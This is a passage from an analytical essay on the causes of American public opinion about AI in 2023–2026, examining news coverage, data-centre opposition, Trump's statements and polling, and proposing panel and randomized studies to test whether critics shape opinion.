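Economic harms alone appeared in about a quarter of the articles, which fits the public's worry about jobs. But privacy appeared in only 13.6%, even though Americans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they were most pessimistic about it. Almost no coverage before late 2024 dealt with the environment, yet by 2026 water and electricity were among the main reasons for opposing data centres. Journalists may have written much more about both since then, so the comparison doesn't rule out that news coverage influenced opinion.

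News coverage of AI's harms varies by country. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a study of six countries, found that economic, social and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of South African articles about AI's harms, 37.3% of American ones and 25.1% of Israeli ones. Misuse, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, got the most attention in Australia (38.6%) and the least in the United States (31.1%).

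The same study compared American outlets by their politics, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check:

| Kind of risk | Left-wing outlets | Right-wing outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Economic, social and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-wing outlets wrote about discrimination more often than left-wing ones, but usually meant something different by it. They complained that chatbots treat conservatives unfairly and that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founders as people of colour. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that rejected applicants of colour and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a face recognition error. Readers on both sides could therefore conclude that AI is biased against their own side.

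In the 27-country sample, right-wing outlets also mentioned extinction somewhat more often than left-wing ones (9.1% vs. 6.8% of articles) and mentioned the environment less often (0.7% vs. 2.4%).

These figures are approximate. The two studies used articles from the same database and period, so they don't independently confirm each other. Paywalls and dead links kept the researchers from downloading most of the articles they had found. In the 27-country study, the language model often put harms in different categories than human readers did, and the researchers kept only the categories it detected fairly well.

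Counting what newspapers print can't show how the coverage affects readers. Right-wing outlets may make their readers worry about censorship, or they may write about censorship because their readers already worry about it. Gentzkow and Shapiro's research on American newspapers gives good reason to expect the second explanation. To find an effect on readers, researchers need to know what the same people thought before and after they saw the coverage.

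### Data centres: did voters move before politicians?

Opposition to data centres is the clearest case of public opinion that seems to have moved ahead of national politicians. In June, *Republicans Question Data Centers* (Caldwell, 2026) described discontent among Republican voters. In July, *Data center popularity low across the political spectrum* (Parks, 2026) reported that opposition to data centres near voters' homes had risen in every political group since January. By late August, 51% of Americans thought new data centres were bad for the country and 20% thought they were good for it, according to *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (YouGov, 2026).

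Politicians described voters as leading them. *American opposition to AI grows* (Alexander, 2026) quotes the Democratic pollster Anna Greenberg, who told the New York Times that the opposition was "very much a bottom up, organic movement". Alexander's state representative said much the same at a meeting that summer. She had found more and more residents furious about data centres, and had learned about the issue from them.

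Republican candidates then took positions that conflicted with Trump's. He supported data centres throughout, and ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) reports that in August he wrote that communities that oppose them "want to be backwards and poor". Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, called for a year without new data centre construction in the state. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, told data centre companies to pay their own way and protect the state's water. In Pennsylvania, the candidates for governor each ran advertisements accusing the other of liking data centres.

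On 15 September, Isenstadt (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Trump's pollster, Tony Fabrizio, was advising Republican candidates to stress the conditions they would put on data centres. Fabrizio would probably not have given this advice if he thought Trump was changing voters' minds.

Some evidence suggests that critics do shape public opinion. Progressive critics and politicians had opposed AI for several years before 2026, so they may have prepared Democrats to dislike data centres. A POLITICO poll in July found that views of data centres were becoming more negative and more divided by party (Long and Blaeser, 2026, *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*). If people were reacting only to noise or electricity bills, we wouldn't expect this growing divide unless those problems affected one party's voters more than the other's. Greenberg also works for Democrats,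 who benefit if people see the movement as spontaneous.

Local effects probably can't explain the whole rise either. A Heatmap survey that Alexander describes found that 75% of Americans opposed having a data centre near them, and presumably many of them lived in areas where none was planned. Those people must have learned about the possible downsides from news, campaigners or other people. A better test would measure opinion in towns before and after a company proposes a data centre, and compare the change with that in similar towns without a proposal.

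The reasons people give for opposing data centres suggest that critics of AI itself played a small part. In a Fox News poll from July, opponents mostly cited energy and water, and far fewer mentioned a dislike of AI. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that concern about AI's effect on the environment had grown over the previous year. Zitron's arguments about company finances and Marcus's about how models reason have little to do with these concerns. Critics who write about water and electricity may have had more influence, but no study has measured it.

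### Did Republicans follow Trump?

Trump's statements about AI changed several times in autumn 2026, which makes them a useful test of whether voters take their opinions from politicians. In mid-September he called warnings about AI a hoax and argued against comprehensive regulation. On 19 September he blamed the hoax on Democrats but also promised an "AI Force" and an official to oversee AI (Stan, *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*, 2026). By October he had set up a task force under the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, October 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails" (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November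 2026).

If Republicans follow his lead, they should have become less worried about AI in late September, and perhaps more open to regulation by November.

*Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, found that many Republicans had not connected Trump with any position on AI. While 77% of Republicans approved of the job he was doing, only 40% approved of his AI policy, and 42% weren't sure. Asked whether they cared more about safety or innovation in AI, 73% of Republicans chose safety, not far below the 80% of Democrats who did. Respondents had only a few days to hear about the hoax remark before the poll, and it couldn't have influenced those who hadn't noticed it.

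Later polls are mixed. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that views of AI improved from 42% favourable and 51% unfavourable in September to 46% and 45% in early October. The timing fits Trump's remarks, but Americans were also hearing good news about AI in those weeks, and the overall figures don't show that Republicans caused the change. A YouGov poll from 18 to 21 September, however, found concern about AI rising quickly.

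Trump had argued for data centres clearly and often, but even his most loyal supporters were more likely to oppose than support one near their home. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes an October CNBC poll that asked about a data centre within ten miles of home. Among voters who identify with Trump's MAGA movement, 29% would support one and 40% would oppose it. Support was 24% among all Republicans and Republican-leaning voters, and 4% among Democrats. People can accept a president's argument that the country needs data centres and still not want one nearby. But in a September New York Times and Siena College survey, 47% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats opposed building them in general, according to Stan.

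MAGA supporters were closer to Trump on AI development itself. Nearly 55% wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27% wanted a pause. CNBC polled them only after Trump's statements, so they may already have held these views.

Party loyalty may change opinion too slowly for the effect to show within a few weeks of statements. In Pew's surveys, Republicans' concern about AI was almost the same in 2026 as in 2025, while Democrats' concern rose. Democrats may have turned against AI partly because Trump and the heads of technology companies promote it, which would be an example of the group cues that Coppock describes. That could help explain why the parties now differ, but not why about half of Republicans are mainly concerned about a technology their president promotes.

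Trump may also have been responding to voters. His tone softened as the midterm elections approached, when his pollster was telling candidates to be careful. The softer tone didn't gain him much approval. EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in November only 26% of registered voters approved of his handling of AI.

### Which explanation fits best?

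The best-supported explanation is that news about AI and its likely harms turned many people against it, and that well-known critics gained readers from this shift more than they caused it. Most Americans had not used a chatbot by 2024, and politicians were not yet clearly divided over AI, so neither personal experience nor party loyalty is likely to have produced the jump in concern in 2023. But nearly everyone had heard that a powerful new technology had arrived, along with warnings about it. In May 2023, for example, leading scientists and company heads signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

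This argument works mostly by elimination, and it leaves critics some influence. Critics issued many of the warnings in the news, and the experiments show that such warnings can change opinions, at least briefly. A critic with a modest number of subscribers could have a lot of influence if reporters adopt their arguments. But nobody has traced an argument about AI from a newsletter into the press and then into public opinion.

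In 2026, public opinion seems to have had different causes on different questions. Electricity bills and local plans, publicised by the news, best explain the opposition to data centres, while party loyalty best explains the growing gap between Democrats and Republicans.

Personal experience has the least support as a cause of hostility. People who use AI heavily are less negative than people who don't, although this may be because people who dislike it stay away. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) avoids that problem by following the same 114 people for more than a year. They came to depend on AI more, and both their positive and their negative feelings about it weakened. They were getting used to AI rather than turning against it. But such a small group may not be representative of the public, and people who lose work because of AI would probably react differently.

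### What repeated interviews would add

Unlike most polls, interviews with the same people at least three times would show whether reading critics comes before or after hostility to AI.

Suppose researchers start in January with people who are neutral about AI and follow no critics. By May, some will have started reading a critic but stayed neutral, and others will have become hostile without reading one. If critics shape opinion, the new readers should be more likely to become hostile by September than people who are still neutral and read no critics. If critics follow opinion, the newly hostile people should be more likely than that same neutral group to start reading a critic by then. Both could happen, and the researchers could compare how often each did.

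The interviews would also need to cover other events, such as losing a job or learning of a plan for a nearby data centre. Either could make a person hostile to AI and lead them to seek out a critic a few months later. The critic would then seem to be the cause of the hostility.

Two interviews are often too few to show how attitudes are changing. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, the average score for negative attitudes rose slightly from 3.45 in the first round to 3.54 in the second, then fell to 3.17 in the third. A study that stopped after two rounds would have reported that people were turning against AI.

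People who drop out can also distort the results. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) describes interviews with museum staff that began with 23 people in 2023 and ended with 19 in 2026. One who left had strongly resisted AI, so the group would have looked more favourable even if nobody had changed their mind. The yearly interviews may also have made the others pay more attention to AI.

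Another way to find a cause is to follow people before and after a known event. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) surveyed employees of a state transport department before they received the AI assistant Copilot and again eight weeks later. A study like this would show whether using AI at work changes people's opinions if it also surveyed a second group of employees who had to wait for Copilot.

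Researchers could test critics' influence in the same way by giving a random half of a group of volunteers a free six-month subscription to a sceptical newsletter. They would interview both halves at the start, when the subscriptions ran out, and a year after that. The second interview would show whether the newsletter had changed anyone's opinion, and the third whether the change had lasted. Researchers could also count how many people then paid to renew. If most of them had disliked AI from the start, that would suggest the newsletter appeals mainly to people who already agree with it.
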